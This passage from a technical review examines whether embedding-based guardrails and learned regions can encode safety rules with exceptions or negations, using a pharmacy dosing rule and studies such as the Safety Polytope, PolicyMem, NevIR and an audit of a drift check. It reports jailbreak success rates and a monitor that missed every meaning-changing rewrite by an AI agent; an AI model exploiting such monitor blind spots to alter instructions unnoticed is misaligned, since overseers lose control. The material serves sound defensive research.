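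The documented thresholds vary widely. API7 uses 0.47 for its denied phrases and 0.3 for its allowed ones, which are customer-service questions such as "how do I get a refund for my order". Both values are for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small encoder. API7 chose 0.47 only because it separates two test requests, a reworded violation and a question about the weather in Shanghai, and advises against using it in production. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* defaults to 0.65 for both denied and allowed phrases with any of its three supported encoder providers, although its own example lowers the allow threshold to 0.60. Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* sets 0.7 for the search and 0.5 for the vector database.

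A threshold's meaning depends on the setting where it was measured. API7 offers no default because similarity scores differ between encoders. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* adds that the right value depends on the phrases, the languages and the traffic, so a threshold that works for one policy may fail for another. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) notes that the score is not a probability that a request is malicious. The recommended procedure is to score representative messages, then log the scores of real traffic without blocking anything, before setting the threshold. An operator who does this properly collects cases and decides the right verdict on each, but uses them to set a single number.

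Some errors arise because the AISIX gateway scores each message separately, which it does so that unrelated history doesn't dilute a short violation. If a customer mentions the pharmacist's confirmation in one message and asks for the dose in the next, AISIX scores the second message without the confirmation. An allow list can also block harmless small talk such as "Ok, thanks", which resembles none of the customer-service questions. AISIX refuses the whole request if even one message matches no allowed phrase.

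The more basic limitation is that the gateway never encodes the operator's rule. Kong gives the example of a rule that allows questions about DevOps (building and running software) unless they relate to exploiting vulnerabilities. The operator has to put DevOps topics on an allow list and exploitation on a deny list, and the deny list takes precedence. This works because the rule allows a topic and forbids part of it.

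The pharmacy rule is a prohibition with an exception, so the same order of precedence fails here too. Suppose the plain violation is on the deny list. In the earlier toy vectors, the exception message had a similarity of 0.71 to that violation, so thresholds of 0.47 and 0.65 would both block the message, and no allowed phrase could override the match. A threshold high enough to let the exception through would also let through dose requests that include irrelevant remarks.

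A condition written into a denied phrase isn't tested separately, because Kong's gateway turns the whole phrase into one vector. One of Kong's denied phrases is "Hacking techniques or penetration testing without authorization". (Penetration testing means probing a system for weaknesses, often at the owner's request.) A request about an authorised test gets through only if the words about authorisation move its vector far enough from the denied phrase's. Two people who send the same text with different intentions get the same similarity score, though WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* claims to enforce "intent boundaries using embedding similarity".

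### Learning the faces from labelled cases

Training on labelled cases can set the region's boundary and weight relevant features differently from irrelevant ones. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, by Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause, introduces the Safety Polytope, which does this with a model's activations.

1. The designer runs labelled texts through a language model and saves the activations at one layer.
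2. A "concept encoder" multiplies each activation by a learned matrix and replaces negative results with zero. This turns the 4,096 numbers of a Llama2-7B activation into 16,384 features. A penalty during training pushes most features towards zero, so that each one tends to respond to fewer things.
3. Training fits the faces of the polytope. Face k has a list of weights φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and a text with features f counts as safe if φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every face.
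4. While the model writes a reply, a correction step looks for the smallest change to the current activation that would bring it inside the polytope. The model then computes its next token from the changed activation.

The third step requires a safe text to pass every face and an unsafe text to fail at least one. If the required margin is 1, a safe text that clears a face by 0.4 adds 0.6 to the training loss, and one that clears it by 1.5 adds nothing. An unsafe text contributes to the loss only through the face the algorithm has assigned to it, usually the one it violates most. The algorithm moves some unsafe texts to other faces they also violate, so that they aren't concentrated on a few faces.

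The concept encoder also allows the region, a polytope in feature space, to be non-convex in activation space. For example, if an activation is a single number t, the two features could be max(t, 0) and max(t − 1, 0). If one face of the polytope limits the first feature minus twice the second to at most 0.5, then t = 0 and t = 2 satisfy that limit, but t = 1, which lies between them, does not. The restrictions on convex regions therefore apply in feature space, and training can produce features that avoid some of them.

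In the main experiment, the labels came from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether attacks can get harmful replies out of a model. Every token in an unsafe reply got the label "unsafe", including words like "the". The accuracy figures below show how well each classifier recovers those labels on held-out data, but not how well it agrees with a written rule. The baseline is an ordinary neural network of about the same size. The last three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over nine kinds of attack.

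| Model | Polytope accuracy | Neural network accuracy | Attacks succeeding, uncorrected | Corrected with polytope | Corrected with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 13% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 56% | 3% | 41% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 28% | 12% | 16% |

The neural network classified more accurately than the polytope in all three models, but the polytope worked better for correcting the output. Correction requires a boundary that shows which way to move an activation, and an accurate classifier may not provide one. But the accuracy columns matter more for encoding a rule, because a region can represent the rule only through how it classifies cases.

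The polytope's verdicts can also be badly wrong on ordinary text. Chen, As and Krause also tried a version that skipped the correction and replaced the next token with "Sorry" whenever the polytope judged it unsafe. Although the polytope was 90.8% accurate on its own benchmark, it interrupted answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as history and law, and Ministral-8B's score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. Gentle correction left the score almost unchanged at 63.3%, but made many of the model's replies to attacks incoherent, so some of the blocked attacks may have failed for that reason.

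The gap in accuracy was smaller on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people labelled with fourteen kinds of harm. With activations from Llama2-7B, the polytope scored 82.2% on all the data and the neural network scored 83.9%. A polytope with one face scored 81.2%, so the additional faces added one percentage point. They helped more in some categories. For animal abuse, accuracy rose from 60% with one face to 93% with fifty, although the single-face result varied greatly between training runs.

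Training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but the faces specialised in different kinds of harm. To find out what each face responded to, the researchers masked words in the BeaverTails texts and measured the effect. One face reacted most to kidnapping, and another to bullying. Without the concept encoder, faces were less specific, and one was strongly associated with eight of the fourteen categories. Many other faces rarely reacted to anything in the training data. The specialised faces correspond to topics, and the researchers did not look for a face that represents a condition, such as whether somebody has given permission.

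A designer could train a polytope on pharmacy messages that include negated requests and confirmed prescriptions. In the theory that Chen, As and Krause cite, the number of messages sufficient for training grows in proportion to t log t / γ², where t is the number of faces and γ is the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. A chain of five alternating exceptions has a margin of 0.08, compared with 0.5 for a single exception, so the sufficient number would be about 39 times as large for the same number of faces. The theory also assumes that some polytope separates the cases perfectly, which is hard to verify for real messages.

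### Two half-spaces, or a cone

The original method needs tuning because the best number of half-spaces to bound a region varies between categories. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate region for each BeaverTails category and replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features. With these features, two half-spaces were best for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5-9B, and the instruction-tuned version of that model reached accuracies of 95% to 99%. In the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two were best for 10 categories, but accuracy was sometimes lower than without the autoencoder. For child abuse, it was 83%, compared with 93% for five half-spaces without the autoencoder.

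A clustering step chooses the number of half-spaces by grouping the unsafe cases and comparing silhouette scores, which measure how compact and well separated the groups are. The silhouette score isn't defined for a single group, so this step can't choose fewer than two half-spaces. The experiment suggests that a few half-spaces are enough for each topic, but it doesn't show that two are better than one.

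Uehara and colleagues also compared region shapes, using one model for all fourteen categories. Its 36 constraints were half-spaces in one version and cones in another, with unsafe texts inside the cones. Cones classified 95.6% of cases correctly and half-spaces 94.0%. Training adjusted the angle of each cone, and nine widened to 90 degrees, at which point a cone becomes a half-space. Part of the difference in accuracy may also come from scaling, since only the cone version gave every weight vector the same length.

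A third version used cylinders and scored 95.0%, even though 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero, leaving only their two flat ends to separate the texts. These different shapes scored within 1.6 points of each other, so the choice of shape is not what limits accuracy on BeaverTails. The benchmark tests only which kind of harm, if any, a text contains, so this result doesn't carry over to conditional rules, where the shape can make a rule impossible to represent.

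All of those scores come from test cases drawn from the same English collection as the training data. The researchers also tried the half-space version on a separate set of 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B. Without any check, the model blocked 82.4% of the harmful prompts and answered 96.5% of the harmless ones. The check raised the share of harmful prompts blocked to 84.1% but lowered the share of harmless prompts answered to 89.3%. It took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for a guard model, which is a language model that judges whether a text breaks a policy. When the guard model checked the replies, it blocked 83.0% of the harmful prompts and let 95.5% of the harmless ones through.

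### Compiling the policy's text

A method that learns from labelled cases doesn't take the rule's wording as input, so changing the policy requires new labels. PolicyMem instead takes the policy's description as input. Its encoder, a small language model with either 0.5 or 3 billion parameters, turns the description into a vector. A second network, the compiler, turns that vector into eight mutually perpendicular unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space, which span the policy's subspace. The same compiler handles every policy, so adding one means running its description through both networks and storing the result.

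To judge a case, the encoder reads the user's message together with the model's reply, and a third network turns the result into a unit vector z in the same 256-dimensional space. The score for a policy with directions u₁ to u₈ is

e = (u₁ · z)² + (u₂ · z)² + … + (u₈ · z)².

In a smaller, three-dimensional example, the policy on medical dosing has the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the policy on privacy has the single direction (0, 0, 1), and z = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The dosing score is 4/9 + 4/9 ≈ 0.89, and the privacy score is 1/9 ≈ 0.11. The vector −z has the same scores, because squaring removes the sign. If the encoder gave a request and its negation opposite vectors, both would therefore get the same scores.

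In the real system, a vector with a random direction would score 8/256, or about 0.03, on average. Bei and colleagues found that unsafe cases scored 0.62 on the policies they broke and 0.10 on the others. With 77 policies of eight directions each, the subspaces can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions, but training includes a penalty that keeps their overlap small.

In the last step, PolicyMem reduces the scores to seven summary numbers, including the largest, the second largest and the average, and another learned module classifies the case as safe or unsafe from these alone. The summary doesn't include which policy each score belongs to, so the order of the policies doesn't affect the verdict, but one policy also can't serve as an exception to another. If a designer stored "gives a dose" and "a pharmacist has confirmed" as separate subspaces, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the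 same verdict as scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

The exception therefore has to be part of a single policy's text. That policy's score can't subtract anything either, because it is a sum of squares. Mentioning a confirmation lowers the score only if it turns z away from the subspace. The encoder could learn to do this, but it would need labelled examples of confirmed and unconfirmed requests.

The compiler would also have to capture the exception in the policy. Replacing "unless" with "if" in the pharmacy rule would make it forbid exactly the requests it now allows. Bei and colleagues proved that the greatest difference between two policies' scores on any case is the sine of the largest angle between their subspaces. If that angle were at most 5 degrees for the "unless" and "if" versions, no message could score more than 0.09 higher on one than on the other. Whether the compiler separates such wordings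 depends on the encoder and the training data, and the experiments with PolicyMem didn't include pairs like this.

### What the policy text contributes

The five datasets behind PolicyMem contain about 228,000 labelled training cases, so the system does not learn its policies from their descriptions alone. Some cases are labelled with the specific policies they break, and training pulls their vectors towards those policies' subspaces. A single 3-billion-parameter version trained on all five datasets had an average F1 of 0.88 on unsafe replies, compared with 0.86 for the best competing guard model. But on three of the five datasets, at least one guard model scored higher than PolicyMem. The largest gap was on WildGuardMix, where the best guard model scored 0.79 and PolicyMem scored 0.76.

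Two comparisons support the geometric design. When Bei and colleagues kept the encoded policies but replaced the subspaces and their scores with an ordinary neural classifier, the average F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.78. They also measured how often reordering the list of policies changed which one ranked first. This happened in 28.3% of unsafe cases for a model that read all the policy texts together, in 5.5% for one that read each policy separately, and never for PolicyMem. A rule's verdict shouldn't depend on where the rule appears in a document, and stored regions, unlike prompts, guarantee that it doesn't.

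Adding new policies is the most useful test of what the text contributes. Bei and colleagues gave a system the descriptions of the 20 policies in a dataset called Aegis 2.0, but no labelled examples from that dataset. The system reached 92% of its fully trained performance at detecting unsafe replies. It was much worse at identifying which policy a reply broke, with a mean average precision of 0.271. This measure is 1 when every broken policy ranks above every other policy. Ranking the 20 policies at random would score about 0.18 if each reply broke exactly one.

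With 50 labelled examples per policy, or about 1,000 in total, identification recovered to 93% of the fully trained level. This modest amount of labelling may be worthwhile for a company that wants to add a new harm category. But the recovery suggests that the system learned what distinguished one policy from another more from the examples than from the descriptions.

Another experiment by Bei and colleagues casts doubt on whether the 92% figure shows that the descriptions were enough for detection. They trained the system on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, this time without adding the fifth dataset's policies. Using the highest score on any remaining policy, the system still separated unsafe from safe replies with an average AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.958 when it had the policies and their training data. Since it detected violations almost as well without the relevant policy,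 it can't be relying much on that policy's wording. This is probably because the datasets cover similar harms, so a reply that breaks a new policy on violence also scores highly on an old one.

This helps with detecting harm in general, but it would be a problem for the pharmacy. A confirmed dose request might resemble other medical policies as closely as an unconfirmed one does. The published experiments vary the number of examples, the order of the policies and the size of the subspaces, but never the meaning of a policy. A better test would keep the messages fixed, change "unless" to "if" in the policy and check whether the verdicts reverse.

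The benchmarks couldn't have revealed the difference anyway. All 77 policies are categories of harm, such as violence, hate and privacy violations. Some category descriptions may contain qualifications, but the labels record only which harms a reply involves, and the scores don't separate out cases where a qualification changes the verdict. PolicyMem's results are therefore good evidence that subspaces can represent harm topics, but they don't show whether subspaces can represent rules with negations or conditions.

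### Keeping evidence and policy apart

Phadke (2025), in *Semantic Geometry for Policy-Constrained Interpretation*, proposes representing the evidence as a region and the policy as a separate scoring function. An encoder turns each piece of evidence, such as "applicant income: $75,000", into a unit vector. The smallest convex region of the sphere that contains these vectors represents everything the evidence could support. The policy gives each point a score from 0 to 1. The system picks the highest-scoring point in the region, but makes no decision if that score is below a threshold or if the evidence vectors don't fit within one half of the sphere. Changing the policy would require no retraining, because the evidence region would stay the same.

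Phadke's claim that extra evidence can never enlarge the region does not hold for the smallest convex region around a set of points. Adding a point can't shrink that region, and enlarges it whenever the point lies outside. The proof in the appendix avoids this problem by switching to a different definition, in which each piece of evidence shrinks the region.

The paper tests the system on mortgage data and reports that it approved no loans that later turned out to be defective. It mentions 100,000 loans, but the approvals and rejections under each policy total only 200. More importantly for written rules, the three policies were numerical limits. The strictest required a loan of at most 80% of the property's value and a credit score of at least 700. The paper assumes there are functions that can compute both numbers from a point on the sphere, but doesn't explain how to build them. For the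 pharmacy rule, the corresponding function would have to determine whether a message asks for a dose and whether a pharmacist has confirmed the prescription, which is the problem the region was supposed to solve.

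## Testing whether negation and other small edits change the verdict

The benchmarks used for the polytopes and PolicyMem test which topic a text belongs to. But the pharmacy's plain violation and negated request have the same topic and opposite verdicts, since they differ only in "Do not". If an encoder gives them nearly the same vector, a simple region that contains one will usually contain the other.

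### Why a sentence and its negation get similar vectors

Most encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The usual method, contrastive training, takes a batch of pairs, raises the similarity between each question and its own passage, and lowers the similarity between that question and every other passage in the batch. If a question is about warfarin, the other passages might be about mortgages or football. Topic alone is enough to distinguish the right passage, so training does little to make the encoder represent "not". It would do more if the batch contained two warfarin passages with opposite advice, but such batches are rare unless someone adds those passages deliberately.

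Many encoders start out as language models, which learn by predicting words from the words around them. A sentence and its negation appear in similar contexts. For example, one drug's leaflet has "take with food" where another's has "do not take with food".

The training data also contain few useful examples of negation. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) notes that MS MARCO, a collection of search questions used to train many encoders, contains little negation. *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) describes the same gap in the training data for encoders that match text with sound recordings, because captions list the sounds that are present, not those that are absent. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding negated captions creates a new problem. Contrastive training treats every other picture in the batch as a wrong match for a caption,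 so "An image without a turtle" would be correct only if all the other pictures contained turtles.

### Search tests

The NevIR benchmark contains 2,556 pairs of documents that differ only in a crucial negation. In one pair, both documents describe how stainless steel replaced nickel in cheap coins, but one says "except in the United States and Canada" where the other says "throughout". For each document, crowd workers wrote a question that it answers and the other doesn't. They couldn't use words that appeared in only one of the documents, so an encoder can't pass by matching words. An encoder passes a pair only if it ranks the right document higher for both questions.

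Random ranking passes 25% of the pairs. An encoder that ignores negation does worse, because it ranks the same document first for both questions. It therefore gets only one right and fails the pair. In 2023, no single-vector encoder passed more than 12%, and most passed between 5% and 10%. The encoders scored this low because they mostly ignored the negation, not because they reversed it. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

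Systems with several vectors per text do better on rules with several conditions, but they passed only 13% and 20% here. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme found that the step that keeps each word's best match ignores negation words. Cross-encoders did best, at up to 51%. A cross-encoder reads the question and the document together, so it can relate "except" to the question directly. But it doesn't compute a separate vector for the document, so there is no fixed space in which to draw a region.

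van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models.

| System | Type | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 25% |
| text-embedding-3-small | Single vector | 16% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Single vector | 19% |
| text-embedding-3-large | Single vector | 23% |
| GritLM-7B | Single vector | 39% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | 65% |
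| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 70% |
| o3-mini | Prompted language model | 77% |

API7's guardrail examples use text-embedding-3-small, which still scored below chance. GritLM was the only single-vector encoder to score above chance. Another encoder, also built on Mistral-7B, passed only 20%, so the underlying model doesn't explain GritLM's result. Van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that GritLM's ability to generate text may help, but they did not test this.

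Retrieval systems also handle exclusions poorly. For *ExcluIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,452 questions that rule something out, such as one asking for science-fiction films from 2019 "besides Avengers: Endgame". A system has to rank the right document above the one about the excluded item, which would happen half the time by chance. Nearly all the systems scored below 60%. The best, an encoder called GTR, scored 68% after training on one collection of questions and 57% after training on another.

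Training on negation helps, but mostly with the kind of negation in the training data. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one single-vector encoder's score on NevIR from 11% to 50% by training it on similar pairs. That training did not improve its score on ExcluIR, and training on ExcluIR did not improve its score on NevIR. Only the cross-encoder improved on one benchmark after training on the other.

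### What a failed search test means for a region

Some region might separate a question from its near-opposite even if the encoder scores low on NevIR. If the encoder ranks documents by dot product, document 1 beats document 2 for a question q whenever q · (d₁ − d₂) is positive. The two documents therefore define a half-space, and NevIR tests only whether the two questions fall on the correct sides of its boundary.

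For example, suppose the questions have the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and d₁ − d₂ is (0.02, 0.1). Their dot products with d₁ − d₂ are 0.03 and 0.01, so the encoder ranks document 1 first both times and fails the test. But a half-space with weights (0, 1) separates the questions. NevIR tests only the boundary set by the documents, but a designer can choose any boundary.

*NSFL* (2026) shows that changing the score can help even when the encoder stays the same. It replaces the negated question's score with twice that score minus the original question's score. In the example, this gives 2 × 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.01, so document 2 now correctly scores higher. On NevIR, the change raised the number of pairs passed by 19–25%. Random disruption could account for some of that gain, since even random ranking beats an encoder that ignores negation. But accuracy on individual questions also rose by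 7 to 10.5 points, which random disruption would not achieve, so the vectors must have contained some usable information about the negation. The method also needs the question without its negation, which a message check usually doesn't have.

### An argument that negation cannot fit

Kang and colleagues argue that some vector spaces can't represent negation however good the encoder is. They analyse spaces like that of CLIP, a model that encodes pictures and captions as vectors of length 1 and scores each match by cosine similarity. The argument assumes perfect encoders and a small world of objects with no overlap in meaning, such as chairs, penguins and lamps. An ideal space has to meet four conditions:

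- Content: a picture is closer to a caption that names an object in it than to one that names an object not in it.
- Attributes: a red car with a black ball gets a different vector from a black car with a red ball.
- Position: pictures of the same objects in different arrangements get different vectors, and similar arrangements are closer together.
- Negation: "not a chair" is further from "chair" than from any other text, and two negated captions are closer to each other than the objects they negate.

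The last requirement reflects the fact that "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are both true of a lamp, while nothing is both a chair and a penguin. Kang and colleagues claim that a space that meets the content condition can't meet any of the others. For negation, the argument has four steps:

1. The ideal vector for a picture of a chair and a penguin maximises its similarity to "chair" and "penguin" minus its similarity to every other object.
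2. If the objects' vectors are evenly spread, they add up to roughly zero. The maximum then lies in the direction of the chair vector plus the penguin vector, so combining objects amounts to adding their vectors.
3. By the same reasoning, the ideal vector for "not a chair" maximises its similarity to every object except the chair, minus its similarity to the chair. Because all the vectors cancel out, the answer is the exact opposite of the chair vector.
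4. Reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are therefore exactly as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", which breaks the negation condition.

With three objects spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, "not a chair" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "penguin" but −0.5 with "not a penguin".

The weak point is the third step. The conditions require only that some similarities be larger than others, but the proof requires the vector to maximise a particular sum. Other vectors meet the conditions without maximising it, and one extra dimension is enough:

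| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| "chair" | (1, 0, 0) |
| "penguin" | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| "lamp" | (−0.5, −0.87, 0) |
| "not a chair" | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| "not a penguin" | (0.3, −0.52, 0.8) |
| "not a lamp" | (0.3, 0.52, 0.8) |

Any two of the three objects have a similarity of −0.5. "Not a chair" has a similarity of −0.6 with "chair", 0.3 with the other two objects and 0.46 with the other two negations, so the negation condition holds. The content condition also holds if each picture of one object has the same vector as its caption, and the vector for each picture of two objects points in the direction of the sum of those objects' vectors. The proof therefore rules out one natural way of placing negations, but not every way.

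Even if the proof were sound, most of it would not apply to a learned region. A text encoder doesn't have to place "not a chair" close to pictures of everything else, and a region doesn't have to score texts by their similarity to an example. In the table, a half-space that tests whether the third number exceeds 0.4 picks out all the negations. A linear check could also easily handle an encoder that places each text directly opposite its negation, which is presented as a flaw in the proof. The main exception is a check like PolicyMem's, which squares its scores and so can't distinguish opposite vectors.

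The argument about attributes would be more serious for a region. If an encoder only added up the contents of a text, it would give "an adult dose for the adult and a child dose for the child" the same vector as the version with the doses swapped, and no region could separate them. Kang and colleagues have some evidence of a similar loss in CLIP. They trained a small neural network to score matches from CLIP's vectors, and on one test of object positions it was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did not report the same experiment for negation.

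### Negation in the vector but not in the score

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, investigated where CLIP loses negation. For many kinds of object, they ranked photographs by their similarity to a caption such as "a dog" and then to "no dog". The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, so adding "no" barely changed the order. With the negated caption, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time. The figure was at most 19% in versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained, some specifically on negation.

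The captions' vectors did contain the negation, however. When Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "not dog", and did the same for other objects, the differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. Ranking photographs by this difference alone placed those without the object above those with it 70% of the time. The ordinary similarity score gives the difference too little weight compared with the object's name. When Alshehri and colleagues isolated the part of each caption's vector that the object's name didn't account for and increased its weight, accuracy on negated captions rose from 12% to about 66%.

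This did not work for every kind of negation. With captions of the form "neither A nor B", the corresponding part of the vector favoured photographs that contained the objects, so giving it more weight didn't help. Negation can therefore have a consistent effect on a vector but in the wrong direction.

These results are encouraging for regions defined on text vectors, because a half-space depends on a consistent direction. But the captions were short and negated only one or two objects. In a customer's message, the verdict also depends on what "not" applies to. A customer who writes "Do not tell me how many tablets to take" is asking not to be told the dose, while one who writes "Tell me how many tablets not to exceed" is asking for a dose limit.

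Kuan and Lee are more pessimistic about encoders for text and sound. Across eight models, the right recording ranked first in 34% of searches, but this fell to 26% when the query also mentioned an absent sound, as in "with no human speech". Subtracting a fifth of the absent sound's vector from the query's vector improved multiple-choice answers but barely improved search, and they concluded that the space itself is flawed. The evidence doesn't establish that, because they tried only this one simple correction. They also found that affirmed and negated captions have similar vectors, but a small difference can be enough to separate them, as the half-space example shows.

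Language models show a similar pattern when they answer questions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared positive prompts with negated versions that reverse the right answer. Most models were nearly perfect on the positive prompts, but all were significantly worse on the negated ones. Negation still consistently shifted the probabilities towards the new right answer, even when the shift was too small to change the model's choice. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't encode the negation.

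### Separating wording from meaning

A common test checks whether an encoder places a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to its reversal. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows that this test is biased, because people usually negate a sentence by adding a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of its words. In the paper's examples, lexical overlap with the original (shared words divided by distinct words across both texts) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full rewrites. The pharmacy messages have the same imbalance, with an overlap of 0.82 for the negated request and 0 for the rewording. If the negated request gets the higher similarity score, the encoder may be ignoring "not", or it may be responding to meaning but more strongly to wording.

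The bias is large enough to make good encoders look useless. Frias tested nine combinations of encoder and settings on two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses were distinct, and telling whether a constraint had survived rewriting. With the usual choice of pairs, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 tests and at most 0.04 in the rest. Reversals were therefore almost always more similar to the original than paraphrases were.

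To remove the bias, Frias wrote four variants of each original sentence. Two keep its meaning and two reverse it. In each case, one variant is worded like the original and the other is worded differently. A fair comparison uses only variants that overlap equally with the original's wording. Each task had ten originals, making 80 pairs of original and variant in total. Frias wrote them without running any of the encoders, so the choice of wording couldn't favour any of them.

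On this test, the AUROC for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite meaning was between 0.44 and 0.82, depending on the configuration and the task. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 on the most important comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that both had an overlap of about 0.72. So some encoders do respond to a reversal in meaning. Wording has a stronger effect, since the same similarity scores distinguished similar wording from different wording with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

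The same bias affected an earlier comparison in the project, where reversals moved the vector less than restatements in all 180 cases. Frias briefly treated this as a main result. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the vector further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Frias suggests that biased tests may explain the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation. But NevIR doesn't have this bias, because the two documents in each pair share most of their words and the questions avoid the words that differ. Its results may be so much worse than Frias's because its documents are longer, averaging about 114 words, while Frias used short instructions. In Keuren and colleagues' test, which also controls for the number of added words, the effects of "not" and "the" were harder to distinguish in longer sentences for some encoders. For the multilingual encoder LaBSE, the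 overlap between the two effects was 0.36 on short English sentences from the web and 0.56 on sentences of all lengths. So Frias's results are probably the better guide to short customer messages, and NevIR's to long ones.

### One threshold for all wordings

A score can rank meanings well among texts with similar wording and still have no single threshold that works for all texts. Suppose texts worded like the original score 0.95 if they keep its meaning and 0.88 if they reverse it, while texts worded differently score 0.70 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.9 works for the first group but rejects every paraphrase in the second, and lowering it to 0.65 to accept those paraphrases also accepts every reversal in the first.

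Frias found this problem in every configuration. The best threshold for similar wording differed from the best one for different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using a single threshold reduced balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15, even when it was the best one for the test data. (Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5.) With five thresholds taken from real products and vendors' recommendations, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525.

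Frias also audited a check in a working system that is meant to raise an alarm when an AI agent rewrites an instruction and changes its meaning. The alarm is triggered when the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite is below 0.60. The check passed all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also passed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. The lowest similarity for any of these edits was 0.83, and replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Even the best threshold for the test data would have achieved a balanced accuracy of less than 0.58.

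The failure varied with the type of edit. In the next table, an AUROC below 0.5 means that meaning-changing edits usually lower the similarity less than faithful rewrites do. The second set of examples came from a separate writing session with no access to the first.

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.16 | 0.07 |
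| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The check therefore did worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities than on negation, which gets most of the attention. Edit size may explain part of the difference, because Frias did not match these two sets for overlap. Changing "must" to "should" replaces a single word, so the vector may move very little whatever the word means. Even so, the check has to catch edits as people or models write them.

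### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias tried three repairs on the same two sets of examples. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing in every row, but the figures in the last row are AUROCs, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the two best encoders | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine similarity with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
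| Use a cross-encoder trained to detect contradictions | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The second repair was meant to correct for the effect of wording, and Frias predicted in advance that it would work. It failed because the relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites had an overlap with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested the repair only on its own examples would have seen a score of 0.750 and might have deployed a check that was barely better than guessing.

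The audit is small, with only ten pairs in each category, so most of the individual results are compatible with chance. One person ran it and one annotator labelled the examples, which a language model had generated in a single style. The second set came from an isolated session with a language model, not from another person. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end.

The audit also covers only regions defined by cosine similarity, so a half-space trained on labelled vectors from the same encoders might score above the AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

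### A matched test for the pharmacy rule

Frias's design can be adapted to the pharmacy rule, starting from the plain violation, "Tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight." As before, no pharmacist has confirmed the prescription.

| | Verdict stays "flag" | Verdict changes to "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording (overlap 0.82) | "Do please tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight." | "Do not tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight." |
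| Different wording (overlap 0) | "What is the right dose of my blood thinner for this evening?" | "Please leave my blood thinner dose out of your answer." |

The messages in the top row each add two words to the original and differ only in "please" and "not". If a check flags the first and allows the second, the amount of wording they share with the original can't be the reason. The bottom row tests the same distinction without any words from the original.

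A similarity guardrail would probably fail the top row. If the plain violation is a denied phrase, the guardrail passes only if the "please" message scores above its threshold and the "not" message scores below it. The thresholds in API7's and WSO2's documentation are 0.47 and 0.65, while every edit in Frias's audit scored at least 0.83. That audit used a different encoder, so the pharmacy would have to measure its own scores. If its scores are similar, the guardrail will block a customer who has asked not to be told the dose.

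This is the opposite of the error that Frias found. The audited system treated high similarity as approval, so it let reversals through. With a deny list, the guardrail blocks requests with high similarity, so it stops harmless negations. An allow list would bring back the more dangerous error. If the negated request were an allowed phrase and there were no deny list, the plain violation would probably be similar enough to get through.

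A trained half-space could pass both rows by learning that "not" means "allow". Two more messages would reveal this shortcut. "Do not forget to tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight" should be flagged even though it contains "not", and "Refrain from telling me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight" should be allowed even though it doesn't. The training examples should use different medicines and forms of negation from the test examples, since encoders trained on NevIR did not generalize to ExcluIR.

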